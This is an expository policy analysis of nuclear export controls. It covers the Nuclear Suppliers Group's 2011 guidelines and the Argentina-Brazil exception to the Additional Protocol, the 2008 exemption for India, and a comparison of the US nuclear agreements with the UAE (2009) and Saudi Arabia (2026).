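Almost every other member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) rejected Bush's plan to ban enrichment and reprocessing sales to newcomers. In 2004 France proposed that the group set criteria for buyers instead, and the United States accepted this approach in 2008. A draft from that year required the Additional Protocol but accepted a "regional arrangement approved by the IAEA" as an alternative, to satisfy Argentina and Brazil. The G8 governments began following the draft in 2009, before the NSG had agreed to it.

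Turkey then blocked the text in June 2010. It objected to wording that let suppliers consider the "stability and security" of the buyer's country and region, because it expected suppliers to treat Turkey as part of the Middle East. *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012) cites an American diplomatic cable in which Turkey argued that the group should not "victimize" a country for having "problematic" neighbours. Turkey lifted its objection once the group dropped the wording. South Africa was the last to agree, at the June 2011 meeting in Noordwijk, the Netherlands.

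The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) sets out the guidelines with the 2011 wording on the Protocol unchanged. Paragraphs 6 and 7 contain the provisions on enrichment and reprocessing.

- *Paragraph 6* keeps the word "restraint" from 1978. It asks for particular care when more than one member has an active refusal of dual-use exports to organisations in the buyer's country.
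- *Paragraph 6(a)* lists six criteria. The buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it, and have no serious safeguards breach outstanding at the IAEA. It must follow the NSG guidelines and have effective export controls. It must also have an agreement with the supplier that guarantees peaceful use, permanent safeguards and limits on resale, and must commit itself to agreed standards of physical protection and nuclear safety.
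- *Paragraph 6(b)* tells suppliers to consult the buyer about its purposes and lets them weigh "any relevant factors" at their national discretion. Hibbs points out that this gives suppliers as much freedom to refuse as the wording Turkey had opposed.
- *Paragraph 6(c)* contains the condition on the Additional Protocol.
- *Paragraphs 6(d) and 6(e)* require suppliers to consult other members before transfers begin, and to encourage buyers to accept supplier or multinational involvement instead of a purely national plant.
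- *Paragraph 7* covers enrichment plants. Suppliers should seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20%, and should as far as possible avoid handing over the technology needed to design and manufacture the machines. A buyer would then get a plant it could operate but not copy.

Under paragraph 6(c), a supplier should authorise a transfer only when the buyer has brought into force both comprehensive safeguards and a Protocol based on the model text. This requirement is stricter than Bush's proposal because a signature is not enough. As an alternative, "pending this", the buyer may be carrying out "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional accounting and control arrangement that the IAEA's Board has approved.

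"Pending this" implies that the Protocol will follow, but the clause sets no deadline and does not define "appropriate". The word "including" makes a regional arrangement one example of what qualifies, but the clause leaves open whether anything else would. Only two such arrangements existed, Euratom and ABACC, and the Euratom members without nuclear weapons already had the Protocol, so in practice the exception served Argentina and Brazil. According to Hibbs, members knew the wording was vague and accepted it to get agreement on the whole package. Brazil made no formal promise to sign, though it agreed to continue discussing the Protocol as a condition for all nuclear exports.

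The condition also applies to enrichment and reprocessing technology, which NSG members have sold very rarely since 1978, and mostly to states that already had it. Viski found no country that, since the group was formed, had first acquired either capability by openly importing it from a supplier. Suppliers therefore gave up almost nothing by accepting the rule. The more lucrative trade in reactors and their fuel stayed under the 1992 rule.

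### Can a regional arrangement stand in for the Protocol?

*The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, defends the exception. Goorevich, who chaired the NSG's Consultative Group, worked on the guidelines. The paper argues that the exception never treated ABACC as equal to the Protocol. It stresses that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other as well as admitting the IAEA, that both already had enrichment and reprocessing technology, and that nobody had raised any problem in the history of their agreement. On this account, the suppliers had judged these two countries' record and might not accept a similar arrangement elsewhere. The paper reads "pending this" as a hope that both will eventually sign.

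Hibbs had argued against the exception a year before the vote, when the draft still described the regional arrangement as achieving "the same objective". ABACC checks declared material, and its agreement with the IAEA gives inspectors no more access to undeclared places than ordinary comprehensive safeguards do. The IAEA therefore cannot conclude that *all* nuclear material in Argentina or Brazil is in peaceful use. Hibbs feared that exempting two states with large nuclear programmes would make it harder to persuade others to accept the Additional Protocol, and said the group should drop the guidelines rather than keep the exemption.

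Both sides largely agree on what ABACC can detect. Jonas and colleagues themselves say that it falls short of the assurance the international community expects. The two sides disagree about how the exception would affect the Protocol's standing, and on this Hibbs has the better evidence. Days after the vote, ABACC published a statement headed "NSG recognizes the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol", referring to the safeguards agreement among the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA. In June 2021, ten years after Noordwijk, neither country had signed the Protocol. On the other hand, when Jonas and colleagues wrote, they knew of no other states calling for regional arrangements of their own, although some observers had expected such proposals.

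### Which states have the Protocol

On 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force, of which 138 also had comprehensive safeguards. The other six were the nuclear-weapon states and India. By June 2026, 140 states had both, according to the Japanese diplomat Shimizu's statement to the IAEA's Board, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*. The most recent additions were Somalia and Guinea.

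At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and another 47 had only the comprehensive agreement, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Somalia and Guinea were not among those 47 holdouts because they had no safeguards agreement in force, so at most one of the 47 can have contributed to the rise from 137 to 140.

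Most states without the Protocol have little or no nuclear industry. Bowen counted 57 UN members that did not have it in force in June 2021. Only five of them had power reactors planned, under construction or in operation. The table adds two prospective buyers to those five.

| State | Place in the nuclear trade, mid-2021 | Protocol, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | NSG member with three power reactors | Not signed |
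| Brazil | NSG member with two power reactors | Not signed |
| Belarus | NSG member, with one Russian-supplied reactor running and another under construction | Signed, not in force |
| Iran | Russian-supplied reactor at Bushehr | Signed, not in force |
| Pakistan | Buying reactors from China | Not signed |
| Egypt | Discussing reactors with Russia | Not signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Planning a nuclear power programme | Not signed |

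A state can also sign an Additional Protocol and not bring it into force for years. Algeria signed in February 2018 and had still not brought its Protocol into force at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*.

### Why states accept it

Export conditions cannot explain most Additional Protocols. The NSG has never made the Protocol a general condition of supply, yet the number of states with one in force rose from 101 in August 2010 to 144 in June 2025. Many of these states had no nuclear industry and no reactor order for a supplier to withhold.

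The US government has offered another explanation. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, its article-by-article analysis of the American Protocol, calls the US signature "a significant factor" in many states' early decisions to accept the Additional Protocol. During the negotiations those states had urged the United States to accept the model's terms voluntarily, and it agreed, with an exclusion for national security. The claim is plausible, since a demand looks fairer when the country making it has accepted something similar. But the administration was trying to win ratification, so it had reason to stress the effect of its example. According to the Arms Control Association, officials told the Senate in January 2004 that American adoption would induce others to follow. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt still had not signed more than twelve years after Bush completed ratification.

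Particular political bargains explain some of the other cases. Iran applied the Protocol for a second time from 2016 as part of its deal for sanctions relief. Taiwan accepted the Protocol and gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its agreement with the United States. *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) attributes this at least as much to Taiwan's need for American support against China. A supply condition probably matters most to a country about to buy its first power reactor, because such a country wants the goods and has no existing plants to protect. Few countries are in that position at any one time.

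### National conditions and Bowen's wider rule

The guidelines let each supplier add its own conditions, and some have. Australia requires the Protocol before it will sell uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Nephew and Bowen report that every US 123 agreement signed between 2009 and September 2025 made the Protocol a condition of supply, and a 2019 statute put further pressure on countries without it. In its 2003 strategy against weapons of mass destruction, the European Union called for the NSG to adopt the condition. The ten governments of the Vienna Group, which include Australia, Canada and Sweden, endorsed it before the 2010 review conference. But Nephew and Bowen say that few countries adopted Bush's proposals individually.

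Bowen's 2021 paper looks for a general rule that the NSG's 48 members could all accept. Its starting point is a single sentence that would make the Protocol a requirement for every non-nuclear-weapon state that imports trigger-list goods. Taking effect at once, it would cut off Argentina, Brazil and Belarus, whose operating reactors need imports, so he considers several ways to soften it:

1. *Reuse the 2011 wording.* Argentina and Brazil would qualify through ABACC. Pakistan and Belarus would not, so China and Russia would have reason to object.
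2. *Exempt existing contracts.* China could keep supplying Pakistan. Members would first have to agree on which deals counted as existing.
3. *Add the Protocol to the 1992 rule.* The two exceptions in that rule, for safety and for old contracts, would then cover the Protocol as well.
4. *Delay the start.* Bowen suggests January 2025 or 2027, which would give governments time to bring a Protocol into force before any trade stopped.

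The second option has a discouraging precedent. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it reportedly declared that the 1992 rule's exception for old contracts covered two power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. In 2010 it announced two more and said the exception covered them too, and nobody could stop it.

The fourth option looks the most promising because it exempts no one permanently, but Brazil would probably refuse it for that reason. The others would exempt most of today's important holdouts and apply mainly to future buyers. They would still be useful because they would apply before delivery, and North Korea and Iran showed how little suppliers can do once a buyer has the goods. By September 2025 the first of Bowen's two dates had passed without any such rule.

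### Competition from Russia and China

A condition set by one country is weaker when buyers can go elsewhere, and American suppliers have become easier to replace. Nephew and Bowen note that only two reactors in the United States have received a construction permit and been completed since the 1970s. These are the Westinghouse units at Vogtle in Georgia, which took more than twice the planned time and money. The owners of a similar pair in South Carolina abandoned them after spending $9 billion. Russia and China have been building reactors steadily at home. Their state companies can negotiate the reactor and the loan together, with more generous loan terms than the US Export-Import Bank would normally give, and Russia will also take part ownership.

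American export law adds to the disadvantage. Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus (2012), in *Nuclear Export Controls*, compared it with the rules of Russia, Japan, South Korea and France. They found that the American system was more complex and restrictive in many respects, and that a licence for a first reactor export usually took a year or more. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US industry, commissioned the study, but much of the comparison rests on published law. Japan, South Korea and France each required their own consent before a buyer passed supplied material to a third country, while Russia asked only for the NSG's standard assurances.

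China and Russia have supplied power reactors to states without the Additional Protocol. China supplied four at Chashma in Pakistan, and Russia supplied two in Belarus and completed one at Bushehr in Iran. The Protocol was not in force in any of these three countries in 2021, and no NSG rule made it a condition for any of the seven reactors. Nephew and Bowen conclude that the United States is poorly placed to ask for more than its rivals do, and that some of its demands may have "little practical nonproliferation value".

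The Protocol is probably one of the easier conditions to impose. About 140 non-nuclear-weapon states already have it, so an American vendor that requires it loses possible sales in only a few countries. Buyers are less willing to give up enrichment and reprocessing permanently. Of the partners in the US agreements in force in August 2025, only the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan had accepted both the Protocol and that restriction. When a buyer refuses the Protocol, an American condition alone mostly sends the order to Russia or China. A rule binding the whole NSG would prevent that, but it would need the agreement of Russia, which rejects making the Protocol compulsory, and of China, which would risk its sales to Pakistan.

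## The 2008 exemption for India

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which then had 45 members, agreed that its members could sell nuclear goods to India, a nuclear-armed state that had never accepted comprehensive safeguards. The group waived its existing safeguards condition for India while members were arguing over whether to require the Additional Protocol.

### Why the 1992 rule shut India out

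The NPT recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so the treaty classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the suppliers' 1992 rule applied to it. Ramachandran, writing in an Indian strategic affairs journal, points out that the rule applied even if India wanted only fuel or a turnkey power station. India could have met it only by opening every nuclear plant to inspectors, which would have meant giving up its weapons.

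India could build its own reactors, but it did not have enough uranium to run them. The government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that India had imported no uranium in 2007 or 2008 and that the domestic shortage would last about two more years. India's power reactors generated 14,927 gigawatt-hours in 2008–09, according to a 2026 question to the government from the MP Saugata Roy. Dawn's *US-India nuclear accord* puts India's reactor capacity in 2006 at 3,310 megawatts. At full capacity, those reactors alone could have generated about 29,000 gigawatt-hours a year, so the fleet was running at roughly half its capacity at most. Apart from Russia's contested shipment for Tarapur in 2001, India had no recent foreign supply.

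### What the United States and India agreed

On 18 July 2005, President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the outline of a deal. The United States would ask Congress to change American law and would press other suppliers to change their rules. India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards, adopt an Additional Protocol for them and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States had other aims besides inspection, and the U.S. State Department (2006) presented the deal as reflecting a "profound transformation" in U.S.-Indian relations.

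In *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), India's Ministry of External Affairs set out how India would separate its civil and military nuclear facilities. The document recorded the two governments' agreement that "the purpose was not to constrain India's strategic programme", meaning its weapons. India alone would decide which facilities were civil, and it would keep any facility inside a larger military site off the civil list, even if no weapons work took place there.

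| Part of the programme | Offered for inspection | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 14 of 22 by 2014, including four still under construction in 2006 | Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2 and Kaiga 1–4 |
| Fast breeder reactors | Future ones that India chooses to call civil | The test reactor and the 500-megawatt prototype at Kalpakkam |
| Research reactors | The fuel core of Apsara | Dhruva, and CIRUS until India closed it in 2010 |
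| Reprocessing | The Tarapur plant, but only during runs with safeguarded fuel | All other plants |
| Enrichment | Nothing | All plants |
| Fuel and heavy water | Selected fuel plants in Hyderabad and two spent-fuel stores | All heavy-water plants, three of which India labelled civil |

Six of the 14 reactors were already due for inspection under earlier agreements, so the deal added eight. India estimated that the share of its power-reactor capacity under safeguards would rise from 19% to 65%.

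The eight power reactors that India kept outside safeguards had a military purpose. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *India ratifies an additional protocol and will safeguard two more nuclear power reactors* (2014), quotes a 2006 interview with Anil Kakodkar, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission. Asked whether the CIRUS and Dhruva reactors already met India's strategic need for plutonium, Kakodkar replied that India also needed capacity from power reactors. The panel estimated that the eight could make about 1,250 kg of plutonium a year, or more than 150 significant quantities. India would have to reprocess the fuel to extract this plutonium, which would be reactor-grade and so harder to use in a bomb. The prototype breeder could add up to 140 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, but it was still under construction in March 2026.

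In return, the United States promised to permit nuclear trade and to help secure India's fuel supply. It would write fuel assurances into the 123 agreement, help India negotiate a fuel-supply agreement with the IAEA, and support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to cover interruptions over the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies failed anyway, it would convene other supplier countries, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. The United States had stopped fuelling Tarapur after 1978, and these promises were meant to prevent a repeat. They also weakened the main penalty available to suppliers, because a country with years of fuel in store has less to fear from an embargo.

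The Congressional Research Service reports that a US law of 18 December 2006 waived the provisions of the Atomic Energy Act that prevented nuclear cooperation with India. The United States and India signed their 123 agreement in October 2008, after the NSG had granted the exemption.

### The safeguards agreement

The IAEA's Board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. The *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (IAEA, 2009), published as INFCIRC/754, follows the old item-specific model. It covers only the facilities that India lists, imported goods that require safeguards, and nuclear material made with either. India adds a facility by notifying the agency, "on the basis of its sole determination", and did not have to list anything until it judged that conditions were right. It sent its first notifications in October 2009, a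 year after the NSG opened trade.

The terms for listed facilities are fairly strict. The agency may enter any reactor that can make more than 60 kg of plutonium a year at any time, and the panel estimates that a typical 220-megawatt Indian reactor makes about 117 kg. A facility leaves the list only when India and the agency jointly decide it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. Chellaney (2008), writing from the Indian side in *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet*, complained that the agreement largely resembled those of states without nuclear weapons and had few features specific to India.

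The preamble to India's safeguards agreement allows India to take "corrective measures" to keep its civil reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted, but it does not define them. India could argue that this permits it to take a reactor out of safeguards and run it on unsafeguarded fuel. The rule on removing facilities from the safeguards list weighs against that reading, as does India's plan, which promised safeguards "in perpetuity". No government has had to settle the question, because suppliers have not cut India off since.

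The United States also kept some control over fuel of American origin. A 2010 arrangement allows India to reprocess it only in two new plants under IAEA safeguards. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, pointed out that India would need years to build even one of them, although spent fuel had been accumulating at Tarapur for nearly 40 years.

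### A narrow Additional Protocol

India's Additional Protocol came into force on 25 July 2014, according to the IAEA. The model text has 30 specific reporting duties. The International Panel on Fissile Materials found that India had apparently accepted one new duty, to report when it exports more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium a year to non-nuclear-weapon states. Indian sources quoted in India Environment Portal's *India more open to n-inspections* also mentioned multiple-entry visas for inspectors and free transmission of data from monitoring equipment at safeguarded sites.

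An additional protocol gives the IAEA powers to search for hidden nuclear work. Those powers would make little sense in a country that openly keeps weapons plants outside safeguards, so India's protocol could be expected to be narrow. But it was narrower than even the nuclear-weapon states' protocols. In a leaked 2009 cable, Gregory Schulte, the US ambassador to the IAEA, reported that it "does not even go as far" as Russia's and China's, which were the weakest of these. He wrote that IAEA staff saw it as a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil.

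The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) granted the exemption in 2008 based on India's commitment to sign an additional protocol with the IAEA. India didn't settle the text until 2009, after the suppliers had given up their power to refuse, which helps explain the terms it got. Canada had made the same mistake when it supplied India with the CIRUS reactor.

### How the suppliers agreed

The NSG's first attempt to agree on the exemption, in August 2008, ended without a decision, as RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) reported. The members met again on 4 September to consider an American draft. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated India's non-proliferation commitments, and on 6 September the group adopted the exemption by consensus. WILPF, a peace organisation that opposed the deal, accused the United States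 of "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had spoken against it. Any one of the six could have blocked the exemption, but none did, so the consensus rule did little to protect the 1992 condition once the United States wanted an exception.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) contains these terms:

- *Trade.* Members may sell India reactors, fuel and dual-use goods for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards.
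- *Enrichment and reprocessing.* Sales of these technologies remain subject to the group's separate rules. In 2008 those asked only for restraint, but since 2011 they have required the buyer to belong to the NPT, which excludes India.
- *Notification.* Members tell each other at each plenary meeting which transfers to India they have approved.
- *Consultation.* Any member can call a meeting if it thinks circumstances require one. The group then follows its usual procedure for suspected violations, which may end in a halt to trade.

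The exemption notes India's moratorium on nuclear testing but, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008), makes no direct reference to future tests. Another Indian test would therefore not stop trade automatically. NSG members would have to agree on a response, and some would lose contracts if trade stopped.

Exporters can check the IAEA's list to see what is permitted. The US Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tells American companies to consult the latest version regularly, because India keeps adding facilities to it.

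### Uranium imports and few new reactors

India kept to its timetable, placing all 14 reactors in the separation plan on the IAEA's list of safeguarded facilities by 12 December 2014. By August 2020 the list had 20 reactors and nine other facilities, and the IAEA published a further addition in January 2023. Four of the six reactors added after the original 14 were Indian designs that no foreign contract required India to place under safeguards. India had a practical reason to list them, because the exemption allows imported uranium only in safeguarded plants.

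| Measure | Around the time of the deal | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors under safeguards or due for them | 6 (2006) | 20 (August 2020) |
| Share of capacity under safeguards | 19% (2006) | About 73% (2026) |
| Uranium imports | None in 2007 or 2008 | 18,843 tonnes in total, 2008–09 to 2024–25 |
| Output from reactors using imported fuel | 3,704 GWh (2009–10) | 39,180 GWh (2024–25) |
| Output from all power reactors | 14,927 GWh (2008–09) | 56,681 GWh (2024–25) |

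The import and output totals come mainly from government replies reported in two Daily Excelsior articles, *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25* and *India's nuclear plants generated 56,681 MU of power in 2024-25*. The 73% figure assumes that the only reactors still outside safeguards are the eight India originally excluded, which account for about 2,350 of the 8,780 megawatts in operation.

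Most of the uranium came from countries other than the United States, which had arranged the exemption. By December 2017 India had received about 4,760 tonnes from Kazakhstan, 2,470 from Canada, 2,110 from Russia and 300 from France, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Shortage of Nuclear Fuel* (2018). Canada, which had ended nuclear supply to India in 1974, signed its contract in April 2015. The government told the Lok Sabha that the most recent deliveries came from Uzbekistan, with 350 tonnes in 2023–24 and 250 in 2024–25.

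Reactor sales were disappointing. The only imported reactors that India added to the list between the first notifications and August 2020 were Kudankulam 3 and 4, from Russia. One reason was India's 2010 liability law. Countries usually hold only a plant's operator liable for damage from a nuclear accident. India's law also let the operator recover compensation from a supplier whose equipment or services were defective, even if their contract said nothing about it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls this open-ended exposure a key factor in foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter the market.

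India replaced that law in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act, which also opens nuclear power to private companies. According to Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025*, an operator can now claim against a supplier only if a written contract says so or if someone caused the accident intentionally. According to PRS Legislative Research, the bill replaced a single liability cap of 15 billion rupees for larger reactors with caps of 1 billion to 30 billion rupees, depending on capacity. It is too early to say much about the Act's effect. In March 2026 the government was still discussing with American companies how to prepare a viable proposal for reactors at Kovvada, in Andhra Pradesh.

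### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and only item-specific safeguards, did not get an exemption, but China kept selling it reactors. China justified the sales, including Chashma 3 and 4 in 2010, under the 1992 rule's exception for existing contracts. Two much larger Chinese reactors near Karachi started up in 2021 and 2022, and work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024. China's foreign ministry has defended the trade as peaceful and consistent with China's international obligations.

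The IAEA inspects these reactors, as it does India's imported ones. Unlike India, Pakistan did not have to offer anything else in return, such as dividing its programme or accepting inspections at reactors it had built itself. The other suppliers had no chance to set terms.

### Did the exemption buy inspection or reward a holdout?

Supporters of the deal can point to the reactors India listed for inspection. From 1992 to 2008, the refusal to sell to India brought no Indian-built reactor under inspection, and the only additions expected were two Russian reactors covered by the exception for old contracts. Over the next 12 years, India listed 12 reactors of its own. By the panel's figures, the first eight can make about 940 kg of plutonium a year, which inspectors now count and India has promised not to use in weapons. Eurasia Review's *Indian Ratification Of The Additional Protocol* adds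 that India carried out its promises on schedule.

The exemption increased inspection but put no limit on India's arsenal. India chose which reactors to place under safeguards and kept out those it wanted for military use. The imported uranium probably helped the unsafeguarded reactors too. World Nuclear News reports in *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates* that domestic uranium now goes to the heavy-water reactors outside IAEA safeguards and meets their needs. Excluding output from imported fuel, India's reactors generated about 17,500 gigawatt-hours in 2024–25. If all of it came from the eight unsafeguarded reactors, they ran at about 85% of capacity, whereas the whole fleet ran at about half at best in 2008–09. Before the exemption, India had to divide its scarce uranium between electricity and weapons. Imports eased that constraint, even though none of the imported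 material went into a military plant.

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the exemption "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" that would undermine both the NSG and the NPT. The exemption did reward India for staying out of the NPT. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had put all their nuclear material under safeguards, and South Africa had dismantled its bombs. India gained access to the same market while keeping its weapons and the plants that supply them.

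There is less evidence that the exemption weakened the rule for other states. The 1992 condition still applies to every other non-nuclear-weapon state, and no NPT member has left the treaty to seek India's terms. More states have adopted the Additional Protocol since 2008, and Brazil was already refusing to sign it before India negotiated its own version. China had also claimed an exception for old contracts four years before the India decision. But when China stretched that claim in 2010, the governments that wanted to object had themselves set the rule aside two years earlier for India, a friendly buyer.

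## The United Arab Emirates in 2009 and Saudi Arabia in 2026

Less than a year after the suppliers relaxed their rule for India, the United States signed a nuclear agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE accepted much stricter terms than any rule required, giving up enrichment and reprocessing and accepting the Additional Protocol. In July 2026 its neighbour Saudi Arabia signed an American agreement that contains neither condition. Both countries are oil exporters and NPT members that had no power reactors when they began to negotiate. Comparing them shows fairly well how far American terms loosened, but it is less useful for explaining why.

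### What the UAE got for giving up enrichment

The UAE announced in a 2008 policy paper that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home. The 2009 agreement made this pledge permanent and legally binding (Cato Institute, *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Members of Congress came to call such terms the "gold standard", and they often use the phrase to mean the Additional Protocol as well as the ban on enrichment and reprocessing.

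Ten days after the agreement came into force in December 2009, the UAE chose a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four 1,400-megawatt reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast, for about $20 billion. The first reactor joined the grid in 2020 and the last began commercial operation in 2024. KEPCO needed the American agreement to deliver the reactors because the South Korean design descends from an American one and Westinghouse supplied parts.

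The UAE bought fuel for its Barakah plant on the open market, signing contracts worth $3 billion with six companies to cover the first 15 years, according to MEED's *Six companies selected to supply nuclear fuel*. Urenco in Britain, Tenex in Russia and Areva in France would provide enrichment, and a KEPCO subsidiary would make the fuel assemblies. India had depended on one supplier for its Tarapur plant and lost it when American law changed. No single government could cut off Barakah's fuel in the same way, and a national enrichment plant would have been an expensive way to fuel four reactors. The UAE therefore had little commercial reason to use the enrichment option it gave up.

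### The promise of equal terms

The renunciation still carried a political risk, because a neighbour might hold out and get a better deal. Under the UAE's agreement, if the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East more favourable terms in a nuclear cooperation agreement, the UAE can ask for the details and then for talks on amending its own agreement to match. The United States would have to agree to any amendment, so the clause does not by itself lift the ban on enrichment.

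The clause made it safer for the UAE to concede first. It also gave the United States a stronger reason to avoid later concessions in the region, because relaxing one buyer's terms would reopen another's. American policy in the following years fits that incentive. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Vietnam's agreement, which entered into force in 2014, fell short of the gold standard, while talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia stalled because Washington insisted on a binding renunciation. The article attributes the difference to American concern about proliferation in the Middle East. Vietnam's terms also gave the UAE no claim to better terms, because the clause covers only the Middle East.

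### Saudi Arabia's negotiating position

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of understanding on nuclear energy in 2008. A full agreement took another 18 years, mainly because Saudi Arabia refused the Additional Protocol and would not forgo enrichment and reprocessing. In 2017 it approved a plan for two large reactors, and in 2023 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the country would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including low-enriched uranium for export. The fuel-cycle plan has little apparent commercial basis. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the 2026 agreement, cites a joint report in which the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency judged Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine.

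Saudi Arabia had also stated a military interest in nuclear technology. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT commitments, but it was slow to accept ordinary inspections. Until 2024 it kept a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures, even though an Argentine company had been building it a research reactor for years.

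Saudi Arabia had other sellers. It asked Russia's Rosatom, the China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO for bids on its first two power reactors, at Duwaiheen, near the Qatari and Emirati borders. The Chinese company had also helped Saudi Arabia explore for uranium.

The Biden administration tied nuclear help to Saudi recognition of Israel, but the Gaza war derailed the plan. In November 2025, the second Trump administration and the Saudi crown prince declared the nuclear negotiations complete.

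### The terms of the 2026 agreement

US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the US-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz signed it on 22 July (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). The agreement runs for 30 years. It calls for the construction of AP1000 reactors, a project worth tens of billions of dollars to Westinghouse, which two Canadian companies own (The Straits Times, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*).

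*Inspection.* A separate bilateral safeguards agreement supplements the comprehensive safeguards that Saudi Arabia already owes under the NPT. Despite the name, the IAEA would do the inspecting, and its Board must approve the arrangement before any cooperation begins. It covers only "covered sites", where all enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and related research under the American agreement must take place. Its main provisions, as the Arms Control Association describes them, are:

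- Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of covered sites, a description of each building where joint work takes place, and a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It must update this information every year.
- It must report its nuclear imports from the United States and where they are.
- Inspectors can enter a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can take environmental samples.
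- If a visit to a covered site doesn't settle an IAEA question, the two governments must consult the agency at once about how to resolve it.

At covered sites, this arrangement is close to the Additional Protocol, including its notice periods. Elsewhere, inspectors would apparently have only the powers that comprehensive safeguards give them. In Iraq, such an arrangement might have exposed the hidden work at Tuwaitha but not the enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

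The United States and Saudi Arabia would start a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion as soon as the agreement took effect. Uranium under the agreement could be enriched only if both governments then consented in writing. Enrichment would at first be limited to 5% uranium-235, and a second study would be required before any increase to 20%, the boundary of high enriched uranium. The United States would not share certain secret data, such as centrifuge designs. President Trump has said that the agreement does not allow enrichment, which is true for now, but the agreement sets out how the two governments could approve it.

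Press reports describe a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run in Saudi Arabia without letting Saudi staff see the machines. Davenport also cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study came out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could still enrich on its own or with another partner after ten years. Neither arrangement appears in the public text. They may be in two side letters that the administration sent to Congress and has refused to declassify. If the ten-year provision exists, the Saudi commitment is closer to a delay than a renunciation.

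Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" for reactors and all parts of the fuel cycle. These include companies that hold or have applied for American licences, companies with US government funding, and any other company that both governments approve. The clause therefore favours American firms without guaranteeing them an order.

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|
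| What the buyer was offered | American technology and parts for Korean-built reactors, and a promise of equal terms | American reactors and fuel, and a study of enrichment |
| What it had to accept | Comprehensive safeguards, the Additional Protocol, and no enrichment or reprocessing | Comprehensive safeguards, wider inspection at covered sites, and American consent before enriching uranium under the agreement |
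| Where else it could buy | France bid for the reactors | Russia, China, France and South Korea were asked to bid |
| What inspectors can reach | Covered by the Protocol: any location the IAEA specifies, to check for undeclared work | Declared nuclear material anywhere, and covered sites at short notice |
| What could follow a breach | The United States can demand the return of what it supplied | The same |

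The last row is the same because American law requires it. Under section 123, the United States must have the right to take back its exports if the buyer tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement. This right is of limited practical use once a reactor has run for years and become intensely radioactive, so stopping fuel and spare parts would be a more useful sanction.

### The 2019 statute and the report that satisfied it

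American law did not require Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment. Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* notes that section 123 requires American consent before a buyer enriches or reprocesses material of American origin, and that earlier administrations asked buyers to renounce both entirely as a matter of policy.

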